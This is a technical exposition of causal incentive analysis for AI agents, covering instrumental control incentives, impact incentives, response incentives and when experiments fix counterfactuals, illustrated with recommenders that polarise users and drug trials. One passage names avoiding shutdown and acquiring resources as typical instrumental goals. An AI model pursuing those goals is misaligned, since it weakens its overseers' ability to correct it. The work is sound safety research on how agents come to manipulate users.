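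To prove that the test never misses an incentive, suppose there is no such path. Then either no directed path leads from the decision to *X*, or none leads from *X* to utility.

- If the decision can't affect *X*, then $X_d(\varepsilon)=X(\varepsilon)$, and fixing *X* at the value it already has changes nothing.
- If *X* can't affect utility, then fixing *X* at any value leaves utility as it was.

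Either way, $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon)=\mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$ in every noise setting, so the averages are equal and there is no incentive. This argument holds for every policy, optimal or not. So if the graph is right and the test rules out an incentive on opinion, even a badly trained recommender can't gain clicks by changing opinions.

For the other direction, if the path exists, we can build a model with that graph in which the incentive is present. The decision can be 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the optimal decision is 1. If the decision had been 0, *X* would have been 0. Setting *X* to 0 while the decision stays at 1 makes every later variable on the path 0, so utility falls from 1 to 0.

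As before, the test shows only that some model with the graph has the incentive. In the earlier example, posts changed the opinions of some users and opinions changed the clicks of others, so the graph has a path from posts through opinion to clicks, but there is no incentive. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph admits one. He suggests it might be possible to prove a result like the one for d-separation, where variables that the graph allows to be dependent almost always are.

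When a model has several decisions, the incentive at one can depend on the policy at another, as in the earlier example with two posts. Carey shows that one can still use the graphical test to rule out an incentive at a given decision by treating the other decisions as chance nodes.

### What the incentive leaves out

An agent can influence a variable without having an instrumental control incentive on it. Suppose people click more on polarising posts whatever their opinions, so that *U* = 0.4 + 0.1*D*. The recommender then shows everyone the polarising post, which polarises half its users. But opinion has no effect on clicks, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on opinion, and the polarisation is a side effect.

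Carey and colleagues originally called the concept a "control incentive". They cautioned that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a blog post Gorman co-wrote, describes a mobile game that picks opponents for new players to make them spend more. Losing to a stronger player with an expensive mace makes a newcomer overrate the mace, but also starts to teach her how to use one. If her purchases depended only on her skill, and not on her opinion of the mace, the game would have no control incentive on that opinion. It would still pick the same opponent, though, and her opinion would rise just as if the game had been trying to raise it.

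In a reply to Gorman, one of the researchers who developed the concept agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect even without an incentive to control it. The researcher said they had added "instrumental" to the name to make this distinction clear. The word also connects the concept to instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. In AI safety, the usual examples are acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

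An incentive can also be present when the agent didn't make its decision in order to control the variable. Suppose the polarising post itself attracts more clicks and polarised users also click more, so that *U* = 0.4 + 0.1*D* + 0.4*O*. The polarising post gives an average utility of 0.7, which would fall to 0.5 without its effect on opinion, so the incentive is present. But the neutral post gives only 0.4, so the recommender would show the polarising post even if it couldn't change anyone's opinion. In the original example, the recommender would switch to the neutral post if it couldn't change opinions. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier definition of intention is more refined here, because it includes only the variables that determine what the optimal policy does.

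The effect through the variable can even harm the agent. Carey says the incentive is present when an agent can influence a variable to increase its expected utility, but the formula requires only that the two averages differ. Suppose people like polarising posts but click less once they are polarised, so that *U* = 0.4 + 0.3*D* − 0.2*O*. The polarising post is still optimal, with an average utility of 0.6 against 0.4. Without its effect on opinion the average would be 0.7, so the formula gives an incentive on opinion. The recommender would do better if it polarised no one, but it would have to give up the more popular post to avoid polarising people. Someone who knows only that the incentive is present can't tell whether the recommender polarises users because of the effect on clicks or despite it.

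The definition also doesn't account for the size of the effect, so a difference of a millionth in the click rate counts as much as one of 0.2. The graph doesn't show sizes either, and Everitt and colleagues list this inability to compare the strength of incentives as a limitation of their approach.

### Impact incentives

To cover side effects, Carey's thesis introduces the impact incentive, which compares a variable's value under each optimal policy with its value under a baseline policy. There is an impact incentive on *W* relative to a baseline π′ if every optimal policy π satisfies

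$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon),W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\big]>c,$$

where $W^{\pi}(\varepsilon)$ is the value of *W* under policy π, δ measures the distance between two values, and *c* is a positive threshold. (Carey's definition excludes descendants of the decision, which must be a slip, since the decision can affect nothing else.)

Suppose the baseline policy shows everyone the neutral post, and the distance is 1 if a user's opinion differs between the policies and 0 otherwise. In the example where polarisation is only a side effect, the optimal policy changes the opinions of half the users. The average distance is 0.5, so there is an impact incentive on opinion for any threshold below 0.5.

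A graph admits an impact incentive on *W* if and only if both *W* and some utility node are descendants of the decision. *W* need not affect utility. If *W* is not a descendant, every policy leaves it the same. If no utility node is a descendant, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has distance 0 from itself. If both are descendants, one can build a model in which *W* and the utility node each copy the decision. The optimal policy then always chooses 1, and a baseline of always choosing 0 gives a different value of *W*.

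Every variable that passes the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive therefore passes this one too. But when policies tie, a variable can have an instrumental control incentive without an impact incentive, contrary to Carey's claim that impact incentives apply to any variable with an instrumental control incentive. If exactly a quarter of users are susceptible in the original example, every policy is optimal, so any baseline is optimal and there is no impact incentive. In Carey and colleagues' explicit version, the instrumental control incentive on opinion remains.

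The impact incentive is counterfactual because it compares each user's opinion under two policies with the same noise. To avoid this counterfactual comparison, Carey suggests comparing the distribution of opinions under each policy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. An experiment can measure both distributions. But the divergence can be 0 even when every user changes her mind. For example, if half of all users favour a proposal and the optimal policy reverses everyone's view, half still favour it.

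Some researchers have proposed changing an agent's objective to penalize moving a variable away from its baseline. Carey points out that this creates an instrumental control incentive on the variable, because the agent gains utility by keeping it close to the baseline.

Whether an influence counts as instrumental or as a side effect can also depend on how one models the agent. Carey credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with an example based on Q-learning, a method in which a program learns to estimate the future reward from each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the model's utility is the reward itself, the action affects utility through the next state of the world, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the utility is instead the program's estimate, which depends only on the current state and the action, the next state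 does not affect utility, and the graph admits only an impact incentive on it. The program is the same in both models, and it may steer the next state just as precisely towards high reward.

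## Can models that agree on every intervention disagree on counterfactuals?

Response incentives and instrumental control incentives are both defined by comparing what happens to the same user under two interventions. No experiment can make this comparison directly, and experimental results usually don't settle it indirectly either. Two models can be interventionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same distributions under every intervention, and still imply different counterfactuals.

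### A pill and a coin

Suppose half of all patients take a pill (*X* = 1), for reasons unrelated to their health, and some patients recover (*Y* = 1). The noise variable *U* for recovery is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

In one model, the pill has no effect and *Y* = *U*, so recovery depends only on the coin. In the other model, the pill flips the outcome, so *Y* = *X* ⊕ *U*, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Patients with *U* = 0 recover only if they take the pill, and patients with *U* = 1 recover only if they don't.

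In both models, each combination of *X* and *Y* occurs a quarter of the time without any intervention. Half the patients recover whether everyone takes the pill or nobody does. Fixing *Y* by intervention leaves half the patients taking the pill. A trial of any size therefore could not show which model was true.

Suppose a patient took the pill and did not recover. In the model where the pill is inert, her coin must be 0, so she would not have recovered without it either. In the model where the pill flips the outcome, her coin must be 1, so she would have recovered without it. The probability that the pill prevented her recovery is therefore 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. Bareinboim and colleagues ask the same question about a patient who took a treatment and died, in an example they adapt from Pearl.

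The earlier bet on a coin toss works like the flipping pill, since changing the call always changes whether you win. We know this from the rules of the bet. We could not have learned it by comparing the win rates of people who call heads and people who call tails.

Both models fit the graph *X* → *Y*, because a variable's function does not have to use every parent. Deleting the arrow would rule out the flipping pill, but no experiment could justify deleting it. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, notes that many researchers take a missing arrow to mean that no randomised trial would find a difference between the groups. By that test, neither model would have the arrow. In a SCIM, however, the flipping pill's model must include the arrow because its function for *Y* uses *X*.

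### Four response types

When *X* and *Y* are both binary, a patient can respond in only four ways, which correspond to the compliers, defiers, always takers and never takers in Heckerman and Shachter's mapping variable.

| Type | *Y* if *X* = 1 | *Y* if *X* = 0 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | 1 | 1 | *a* |
| Helped | 1 | 0 | *h* |
| Harmed | 0 | 1 | *g* |
| Never recovers | 0 | 0 | *n* |

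The trials measure the share of patients who recover when everyone takes the pill, *a* + *h*, and when no one does, *a* + *g*. The four shares also sum to 1, which gives three equations in four unknowns and leaves one free parameter. The inert pill (*a* = *n* = ½), the flipping pill (*h* = *g* = ½) and any mixture of the two therefore fit the same trial results.

Suppose instead that 60% of patients recover with the pill and 40% without it. Then *h* = 0.6 − *a* and *g* = 0.4 − *a*, and the remaining share is *n* = *a*. No share can be negative, so *a* can be anything from 0 to 0.4:

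| Always (*a*) | Helped (*h*) | Harmed (*g*) | Never (*n*) | Outcome depends on the pill (*h* + *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The average effect, *h* − *g*, is 0.2 in every row, but the pill could help 20% of patients and harm nobody, or it could help 60% and harm the other 40%.

The share *h* is called the probability of necessity and sufficiency, because for these patients the pill is both necessary and sufficient for recovery. To bound it in general, write $p_1$ and $p_0$ for the recovery rates with and without the pill. The share *a* can't exceed either rate. It also can't be less than $p_1+p_0-1$, because two groups that together make up more than the whole population must overlap by at least the excess. Since $h=p_1-a$,

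$$\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)\;\le\; h\;\le\;\min(p_1,\;1-p_0).$$

With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, this gives the range from 0.2 to 0.6. The same limits on *a* give the range for the share whose outcome depends on the pill:

$$|p_1-p_0|\;\le\; h+g\;\le\;\min(p_1+p_0,\;2-p_1-p_0),$$

which here runs from 0.2 to 1.

Tian and Pearl (2013) derived sharp bounds on such quantities in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000. "Sharp" means that data of the given kind can't narrow the bounds further. They used linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values of a quantity subject to linear constraints like the three equations above. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) points out that their method assumes nothing about the causal structure except that it fits the data.

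### Three models of one patient

When variables are continuous, there is even more freedom. De Lara imagines a randomised trial in which patients receive a dose *t* between 0 and 10. Their health outcome is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of

$$m(t)=10\sin(\pi t/14).$$

The mean outcome is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. A patient called Alice received dose 4 and had an outcome of 5, well below average. What would her outcome have been on dose 6?

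De Lara gives three structural causal models that reproduce the trial's results exactly. In one, each patient's advantage or disadvantage is the same at every dose, so patients keep their rank. In another, it changes sign above dose 5, so the patients who do best on dose 4 do worst on dose 6. In the third, it varies gradually and randomly with the dose, and its values at doses 4 and 6 have a correlation of about 0.61. (The printed formula lacks a minus sign, without which the correlation would exceed 1.) The figures in this table follow from his equations.

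| Model | Alice's outcome on dose 6 | Patients who do worse on dose 6 than on dose 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks stay the same | 6.9 | none |
| Ranks reverse | 12.6 | about 17% |
| Ranks partly persist | 8.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 | about 1.5% |

Anyone relying on the trial would conclude that dose 6 is better by 1.9 units on average. But the models differ on whether it would have helped Alice by 1.9 or 7.6 units, and on whether it harms anyone.

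These models differ only in how they link a patient's outcomes at different doses, and De Lara shows that the same is true in general of models that agree on every intervention. For each variable, one can list the values it would take under every possible setting of its parents. Experiments determine the probability distribution of each entry on its own (its marginal distribution), but not the joint distribution, which describes how the entries vary together. De Lara defines a *counterfactual model* as a causal graph with its experimental probabilities and, for each variable, a joint distribution that has the same marginals.

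In the pill example, the list has two entries, recovery with the pill and recovery without it. The shares *a*, *h*, *g* and *n* form the joint distribution of these two entries, and the rates $p_1$ and $p_0$ give the marginals.

De Lara proves that every counterfactual model corresponds to some structural causal model with independent noise (subject to a technical condition when variables are continuous). He also proves that two such structural models agree on all counterfactuals exactly when they correspond to the same counterfactual model. For example, relabelling the two sides of the coin in the flipping model changes the function for *Y* but not the counterfactual model, so every counterfactual stays the same. He credits Balke and Pearl with introducing this way of rewriting structural models in 1994 to compute bounds.

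Because the noise terms are independent, one can choose the joint distribution for each variable separately. These choices then combine along the graph. For example, a counterfactual about opinion and clicks depends on how each user's opinion would respond to different posts and how her clicks would respond to different opinions.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Yes. Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem implies that for almost every structural causal model *M*, another model with the same variables matches *M* on all interventions but differs on some counterfactual. They say that the counterfactual level *collapses* to the interventional level for *M* if no such model exists. The theorem also implies that associations almost never determine the effects of all interventions.

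Each class of models that agree on all counterfactuals corresponds to a point in a finite-dimensional space. "Almost never" means that the points where a collapse occurs have zero volume in this space, so a point drawn at random from any smooth distribution over it has zero probability of being one of them.

If patients' reasons for taking the pill are unrelated to their health, we can picture the possible values of *a*, *h*, *g* and *n* as a tetrahedron with one corner for each response type. Models that agree on every trial lie along a line segment inside it. The segment shrinks to a point only when $p_1$ or $p_0$ is 0 or 1. Those points make up four of the tetrahedron's six edges, so they have zero volume.

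The proof starts from a model and makes a small change that no experiment can detect. The change swaps the no-pill outcomes of a small share ε of patients who always recover with those of an equal share who never do. The first group now recovers only with the pill and joins the helped, while the second recovers only without it and joins the harmed. The recovery rates stay the same, but *h* and *g* both rise by ε.

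Exceptions to the theorem may still be common in practice. A smooth distribution gives zero probability to exactly deterministic relationships, but engineers often write deterministic programs. The theorem also concerns exact agreement on *all* counterfactuals. A model escapes collapse even if interventional data leave only one obscure counterfactual undetermined, or if the range for each counterfactual is very narrow.

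Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version in which the exceptional cases form a *meager* set, which is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. A set is nowhere dense if every open region of the space contains a smaller open region that misses the set. This version doesn't depend on volumes or on drawing models at random.

Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of statistical tests is sure to accept it eventually when it is true, while keeping the risk of wrongly accepting it within a fixed bound. Verifiable hypotheses correspond to open sets, and the only open set a meager set contains is the empty one. So nobody could verify that experiments determine all the counterfactuals in their case, even if they had unlimited data from every conceivable experiment and knew the order of the variables in time.

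For example, if a million patients take the pill and all recover, the true recovery rate may be 1, or it may be 0.9999999. Of these, only a rate of exactly 1 determines *h*, and no number of recoveries can establish that rate, though a single failure would refute it. The range for *h* is never wider than the smallest of $p_1$, $p_0$, $1-p_1$ and $1-p_0$, so the million recoveries would still show beyond reasonable doubt that the range is tiny.

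### Counterfactuals that experiments do determine

Some counterfactuals have the same answer in all interventionally equivalent models. One example, from Shpitser and Pearl's *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012), is how people who received one of two treatments would have fared, on average, with the other.

For example, with the earlier drug that helps only patients with a natural resistance, survival would be 25% if everyone took it and 40% if nobody did. In the clinic, 29% of patients take the drug, and 21.5% of all patients take it and survive.

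If everyone took the drug, these 21.5% would still survive, because they already take it. The other 3.5 percentage points of the 25% must come from the patients who normally go without the drug, who make up 71% of the total. Only about 5% of them would therefore survive on the drug, whereas 32% survive without it. The same subtraction shows that about 60% of the patients who take the drug would have survived without it, compared with the 74% who survive with it. Trials and clinic records together therefore establish that the doctors give the drug to the group whose survival rate it raises and withhold it from the group whose survival rate it would lower.

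The subtraction works because there are only two treatments. With three, the patients who normally receive the other two would contribute separate unknown amounts, and the data would determine only their sum.

The data no longer determine the answer once we also take into account what happened to the patient. Of those who went without the drug and died, anywhere from 0% to 7% could have survived on it, according to the data, and the full model gave about 2%. Of those who went without it and survived, the data allow between 85% and 100% to have died on it, and the model gave about 89%. De Lara makes a similar distinction. If age is the only common cause of treatment and recovery, the average effect is determined for patients of a given age, but generally not for patients of that age *who recovered*, because their recovery is evidence about their noise.

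Tian and Pearl showed that clinic records can still narrow the bounds. The share of all patients whom the drug would save is between 0% and 25% based on the trials alone, and between about 4% and 15% when the records are added.

Knowing the graph can settle further questions. Shpitser and Pearl give an algorithm that takes a graph and a counterfactual, and either expresses the counterfactual's probability in terms of experimental results or reports failure. They prove that when it fails, no such formula exists. The algorithm draws a copy of the graph for each hypothetical situation, lets the copies share their noise, and merges variables that must be equal. It then splits the problem into parts that share no noise. Experiments can measure every part if each involves only one consistent set of interventions. The algorithm fails if any part requires the same noise under two conflicting settings.

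In one worked example, simplified here from two drugs to one, a patient has taken one dose of a drug, and a researcher wants to know how likely a symptom would have been with another dose. A hidden factor affects both the dose and the symptom, but the drug affects the symptom only through an intermediate variable *W*. One experiment sets the dose and measures *W*. Another sets *W* and measures the symptom, while recording which dose each patient would take anyway. Multiplying the two results for each value of *W* and summing the products gives the answer. No patient has to take two doses, because the noise for *W* is independent of the hidden factor.

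### Why extreme probabilities leave no freedom

In the polarisation example, experiments determine every counterfactual about posts, opinions and click rates. If the polarising post is the treatment and "polarised" is the outcome, then $p_1=0.5$ and $p_0=0$. Nobody is polarised after a neutral post, so *a* + *g* = 0 and both shares are 0. That leaves *h* = 0.5 and *n* = 0.5. Half of all users would become polarised only if they saw the polarising post, and the other half would never become polarised. An analyst could work this out without knowing that susceptibility exists.

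If 10% of users became polarised after a neutral post, models that agree on every intervention could again disagree on counterfactuals. The polarising post could cause polarisation in anywhere from 40% to 50% of users, and it could prevent it in up to 10%.

The models can't disagree about how the click rate depends on post and opinion either, since it has a single value for each combination of the two. This would change if *U* recorded whether a user clicked instead of the click rate. A polarised user would then click on a polarising post with probability 0.7 and on a neutral one with probability 0.8, and experiments couldn't determine whether a particular user who clicked on one would have clicked on the other.

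The recommender that guesses a user's taste from her last click is an example without extreme probabilities. Her history indicates politics with probability 0.8 if she likes politics and 0.2 if she likes sport. By the same bounds, a change of taste would change the history of at least 60% of users, and possibly all.

Recording more variables can move the probabilities toward 0 or 1. If researchers could observe each patient's coin in the pill example, patients with *U* = 0 who took the pill would never recover if it is inert and would always recover if it flips the outcome. One trial would then distinguish the two models. They are interventionally equivalent only as long as the coin remains part of the noise.

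## Do incentives differ between models that agree on every intervention?

Two structural causal influence models can predict the same result for every experiment and still give an agent different incentives. This never happens with value of information or value of control, but it can happen with response incentives and instrumental control incentives, as the two pairs of models below show. These pairs are new constructions that apply Everitt and colleagues' definitions to variants of the pill and the coin.

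Two SCIMs are "interventionally equivalent" if they have the same graph and, given the same policy, the same distributions under every intervention.

### Value of information and value of control

An experimenter can fix all of a variable's parents and record how often the variable takes each value. Because the noise terms are independent, this gives the variable's factor in the joint distribution. Equivalent models therefore share every factor, even for combinations of parent values that never occur without intervention. Each policy also has the same expected utility in equivalent models, so the models have the same optimal policies.

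Letting the agent observe another variable gives it more policies to choose from but doesn't change the factors, so the gain in utility is the same in both models. As explained earlier, the gain from controlling a variable also depends only on the factors, so it is the same in both models.

This applies only to variables that are nodes in the model. In the earlier physician example, the value of knowing each patient's type differed between two sets of shares of patient types, even though no trial could distinguish them. But the type was part of the noise in that example. If the modeller makes it a node, the two models give it different distributions and are no longer equivalent.

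### A response incentive that experiments leave open

Suppose each user of a recommender belongs to one of two equally large groups, *X* = 0 or *X* = 1. Each user states a favourite topic when she signs up, either sport (*O* = 0) or politics (*O* = 1). The recommender sees the topic but not the group and picks a post *D*. Its utility *U* is 1 if the post matches the topic (*D* = *O*) and 0 otherwise. The causal graph has the arrows *X* → *O*, *O* → *D*, *O* → *U* and *D* → *U*.

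Let *C* be a fair coin that belongs to the noise for *O*. The models differ only in the function for the user's topic:

- In the *inert* model, *O* = *C*, so the group has no effect on anyone's topic.
- In the *flipping* model, *O* = *X* ⊕ *C*, so every user would have the other topic if she were in the other group.

In both models, half of each group prefers politics, and this stays true if someone moves every user into the same group. Fixing the topic or the post also gives the same results in both. The only optimal policy is *D* = *O*, which always earns 1.

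In the flipping model, changing a user's group changes her topic, and the recommender then shows her a different post, so the group has a response incentive. In the inert model, changing the group changes neither the topic nor the post, so no policy can respond to the group and it has no response incentive.

Reading the recommender's code would not help tell the models apart, because its rule is *D* = *O* in both. The uncertainty is about how users' topics depend on their group. In De Lara's terms, the models have the same marginals for a user's topic in each group, but they differ in how they link the topic a user would have in one group to the topic the same user would have in the other.

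Counterfactual fairness also differs. The optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to the group in the inert model but not in the flipping model. A regulator who only compared the groups would find that each receives political posts half the time.

### What a shift in decisions proves

The flipping model is hard to detect because changing the group leaves the overall share of political posts the same. A change in the share would prove that the policy responds to the group, because a policy that doesn't respond to *X* makes the same decision in every noise setting with and without the intervention, so each decision keeps the same probability.

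The size of the shift gives a minimum for how often the decision changes. Cases where it stays the same contribute equally to both distributions, so

$$P(D_x\neq D)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\sum_d\big|P(D=d\mid \mathrm{do}(X=x))-P(D=d)\big|.$$

Establishing a response incentive this way requires a shift under every optimal policy. Equivalent models have the same optimal policies, so this condition holds in all of them or in none.

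In the example of a university that predicts grades, all models that agree on every intervention have a response incentive on race. The best policy predicts high grades for students from the first school, which takes 80% of one racial group and 20% of the other. Because these shares differ by 60 percentage points, at least 60% of students would receive a different prediction if their race were different. The models can disagree only about the exact percentage, which can be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

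Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out overall. Suppose that moving users into group 1 raises the share of political posts from 40% to 60% among young users and lowers it from 60% to 40% among equally many older users. The overall share stays at 50%, but an experimenter who compares results by age will see both shifts. The same comparison works for any variable that *X* doesn't affect.

The reverse inference fails because a policy can respond to *X* without any shift. In the recommender example, let *q* be the share of users whose topic would be different if they were in the other group. For any *q* between 0 and 1, some model matches both the inert model (*q* = 0) and the flipping model (*q* = 1) on every intervention. All of these models except the inert one have a response incentive, so even perfect experimental data could not establish that the incentive is absent.

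Only one model in the range lacks the incentive, but that doesn't mean the incentive is probably present, because the definition counts even the rarest response. A designer wants to know the value of *q*, and the experiments give no information about it.

There are two other ways to prove that the incentive is absent. One is to find an optimal policy that doesn't depend on its observations, as in the earlier variant where the best policy was to predict a high grade for everyone. The other is to use the graph.

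Designers sometimes aim to make the two distributions exactly equal, for example by scaling a test so that every group has the same distribution of marks, although two probabilities drawn at random would almost never match. Most of the uncertainty also remains when the difference is tiny. If 50% of one group and 50.1% of the other receive political posts, the response incentive is certainly present, but the share of users whose post depends on their group could be anything from 0.1% to 99.9%.

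### When experiments settle instrumental control

An instrumental control incentive depends on the nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$, which combines the actual decision with the value *X* would have had after another decision *d*. No experiment can produce this combination for a known individual, but the definition uses only its average, which experiments often determine.

Suppose the policy picks the decision *d*\* in the context $\mathrm{pa}^D$, and let *z* stand for the values of all the variables that the decision cannot affect, including the agent's observations. The *mediation formula* is

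$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}^D]=\sum_z P(z\mid \mathrm{pa}^D)\sum_x P(x\mid \mathrm{do}(D=d),z)\;\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}\mid \mathrm{do}(D=d^*,X=x),z].$$

One experiment uses the alternative decision and records how often *X* takes each value. Another uses the actual decision, sets *X* to each value in turn and measures utility. The formula combines the results separately for each *z* and then averages over *z*. If the policy randomises, one also averages over its decisions.

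In the original polarisation example, no one becomes polarised after a neutral post. Suppose instead that 10% do, while the polarising post still polarises 50%. The polarising post remains optimal, with an average click rate of 0.5 against 0.44. Users who see it click at a rate of 0.7 if they are polarised and 0.3 if they are not. Giving them the opinions they would have had after the neutral post lowers the average to

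$$0.1\times 0.7+0.9\times 0.3=0.34.$$

The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. As before, equivalent models differ in which users the polarising post would polarise. But the average is 0.34 in all of them, because the effect of an opinion on clicks doesn't depend on how the user came to hold it.

Omitting a relevant variable from *z* can make an incentive appear where there is none. In the earlier example, posts can polarise only susceptible users, while opinions affect the clicks of only the other users. Suppose a neutral post is optimal, with a click rate of 0.4, and polarisation would raise a non-susceptible user's click rate by 0.4. An analyst who ignores susceptibility finds that the polarising post would polarise half of all users, and that polarising everyone would raise the average click rate by 0.2. Combining these gives 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5,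 which suggests an incentive. But within each type of user the result is 0.4, the same as without the change, so there is no incentive.

Carey gives two models that have different counterfactuals but, by this formula, the same instrumental control incentive. An agent decides whether to run a sprinkler, and its utility is 1 if the grass is healthy and 0 otherwise. In the first model, 90% of lawns are healthy only with the sprinkler and 10% only without it. In the second, 80% are healthy only with the sprinkler, 10% are always healthy and 10% never are. (Carey prints 90%, 5% and 5% for the second model, but then interventions would not have the same effects as in the first.) In both models, giving the grass the health it would have had without the sprinkler lowers expected utility from 0.9 to 0.1, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the grass.

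Impact incentives can differ between these two models because they are defined by comparing each lawn under two policies. If the baseline policy is never to run the sprinkler, the optimal policy changes the health of every lawn in the first model and 80% of lawns in the second. Only the first model has an impact incentive if the threshold is 90%, but both have one if it is 50%.

### The recanting witness

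The mediation formula multiplies two experimental results, which is valid only if they are independent once *z* is fixed. Because the noise terms are independent, this independence can fail only if there is a recanting witness, a variable *W* that the decision affects and that affects utility both through *X* and by a path that avoids *X*. The value of *X* after the alternative decision then gives information about *W*'s noise, which also affects utility by the path that avoids *X*.

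For example, a streaming service opens a session with one of two songs, *D* = 0 or *D* = 1. Afterwards the user's mood *W* is calm (0) or lively (1). Software then picks a playlist *X* to match her mood, so *X* = *W*. She keeps listening only if the playlist suits her mood. The service's utility is 1 if she keeps listening, plus 0.1 if it opened with song 0, which is cheaper to license. The arrows are *D* → *W*, *W* → *X*, *W* → *U*, *X* → *U* and *D* → *U*.

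Let *C* again be a fair coin. In the inert model the song has no effect on mood, so *W* = *C*. In the flipping model *W* = *D* ⊕ *C*, so each user's mood would be the opposite after the other song. In both models, half of all users are lively after either song, and the models agree on every intervention. The playlist always suits the user's mood, so song 0 is optimal and earns 1.1.

To test for an instrumental control incentive on the playlist, we give each user the playlist she would have had after song 1, but leave her mood as it is after song 0.

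- In the flipping model, her mood after song 1 would have been the opposite, so the playlist is now wrong for everyone. Utility falls from 1.1 to 0.1, and the incentive is present.
- In the inert model, her mood would have been the same, so the playlist is too. Utility stays at 1.1, and there is no incentive.

Applying the mediation formula anyway would give 0.6 for both models. It treats the moods after the two songs as if they came from separate tosses of the coin, which would make the playlist wrong for half of users.

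*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) derived graphical conditions under which experiments determine the effect of one variable on another along chosen paths. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), if the graph has no hidden variables, such an effect can be determined exactly when there is no recanting witness for those paths. The name refers to a witness who retracts earlier testimony. In the example, the calculation uses the mood after song 1 to pick the playlist, but then has to use the mood after song 0 to determine whether the user keeps listening.

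The result is about what the graph guarantees, so experiments can still settle particular cases. Let *q* now be the share of users whose mood would differ between the two songs. The altered playlist gives a utility of 1.1 − *q*. If song 0 left 40% of users lively and song 1 left 60%, *q* would have to be at least 0.2. Utility would then fall to between 0.1 and 0.9, and every equivalent model would have the incentive.

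A shift in the mediator doesn't always establish whether the incentive is present, however, because the incentive is defined by comparing average utilities. Suppose 60% of users are lively after song 0 and 40% after song 1. Ignore licensing costs, and let utility be hours of listening. A lively user listens to a lively playlist for one hour, a calm user would listen to one for two hours, and nobody listens to a calm playlist. Song 0 is optimal, with an average of 0.6 hours. If song 0 is played but users get the playlists they would have received after song 1, the average is 0.4 + *r* hours, where *r* is the share of users who are calm after song 0 but would be lively after song 1. Experiments show only that *r* is between 0 and 0.4. The altered playlists could therefore reduce average listening to 0.4 hours, increase it to 0.8 or leave it at 0.6, so the data can't establish whether the incentive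 is present.

Recanting witnesses are probably common in real recommender systems. A polarising post might make a user angry, and her anger might both change her opinion and make her click more. Anger is then a recanting witness for the incentive on opinion. The graph can't omit it, because a SCIM must include every common cause.

### Nearby questions that experiments can answer

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) sets out what can still be determined when there is a recanting witness. In the notation of the streaming example, there are four paths from the song to utility:

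1. *D* → *U*
2. *D* → *W* → *U*
3. *D* → *W* → *X* → *U*
4. *D* → *X* → *U*, which is missing from the example because the song affects the playlist only through mood.

Separating all four effects requires five nested counterfactuals, and standard assumptions identify four of them. In the fifth, the playlist depends on the value mood would take after one song, while everything else depends on the value it would take after the other. This same combination defines the incentive on the playlist. Without the fifth counterfactual, we can determine the sum of the effects along the second and third paths, but not each effect separately.

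An analyst can therefore use Carey's version of the incentive for sets of variables to ask about mood and playlist together. If users have both the mood and the playlist they would have had after song 1, the playlist suits them and utility is 1.1 in both models, so there is no incentive on the pair. There is none on mood alone either, because the playlist follows the mood.

A narrower question is whether the decision affects utility through *X* but not through the witness. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) explains that this effect can be determined if the witness is observed and certain variables are independent across the hypothetical situations. They are independent in a SCIM because its noise terms are independent. In the streaming example, the effect is zero because the software uses only mood.

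Thus, in both models, the answer to both questions is that there is no effect. The incentive in the flipping model appears only when we change the playlist and leave the mood alone, which the service could not do by choosing a song, so it is a doubtful guide to the service's behaviour. But neither question is a full replacement. If a recommender polarises people by making them angry, the narrower question leaves this out, while the broader one also counts every click that comes from anger alone.

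### Why the graphical tests are unaffected

Both models in each pair have the same graph, so a graphical test must give them the same result. In the first pair, the path *X* → *O* → *D* remains in the minimal reduction, so the graph admits a response incentive on the group. In the second, the graph contains the path *D* → *W* → *X* → *U*, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the playlist. These results are correct for both models, since admitting an incentive means only that some model with the graph has it.

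If a graph lacks the path, no model with that graph has the incentive. The proofs show that the relevant variable keeps the same value in each noise setting, so it doesn't matter how a model links what would happen under different interventions. For example, if the designers of the first recommender hide the user's topic from it, neither model has a response incentive on the group, so the designers don't need to know whether a user's topic depends on her group.

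Analysts do need to know that the graph is right. An analyst whose experiment found no average effect of group on topic might delete the arrow *X* → *O* and conclude that there was no response incentive. In the flipping model, that conclusion would be wrong for every user.

In Carey's thesis, a chance or utility node has an incoming arrow from another variable only if the node's function depends on that variable. Under this convention, the inert model has no arrow from group to topic, so the graphical test correctly rules out the incentive. But the two models then have different graphs, and no experiment can determine which graph is right. Choosing between them requires other information, such as a designer's knowledge that a program never receives a certain input.

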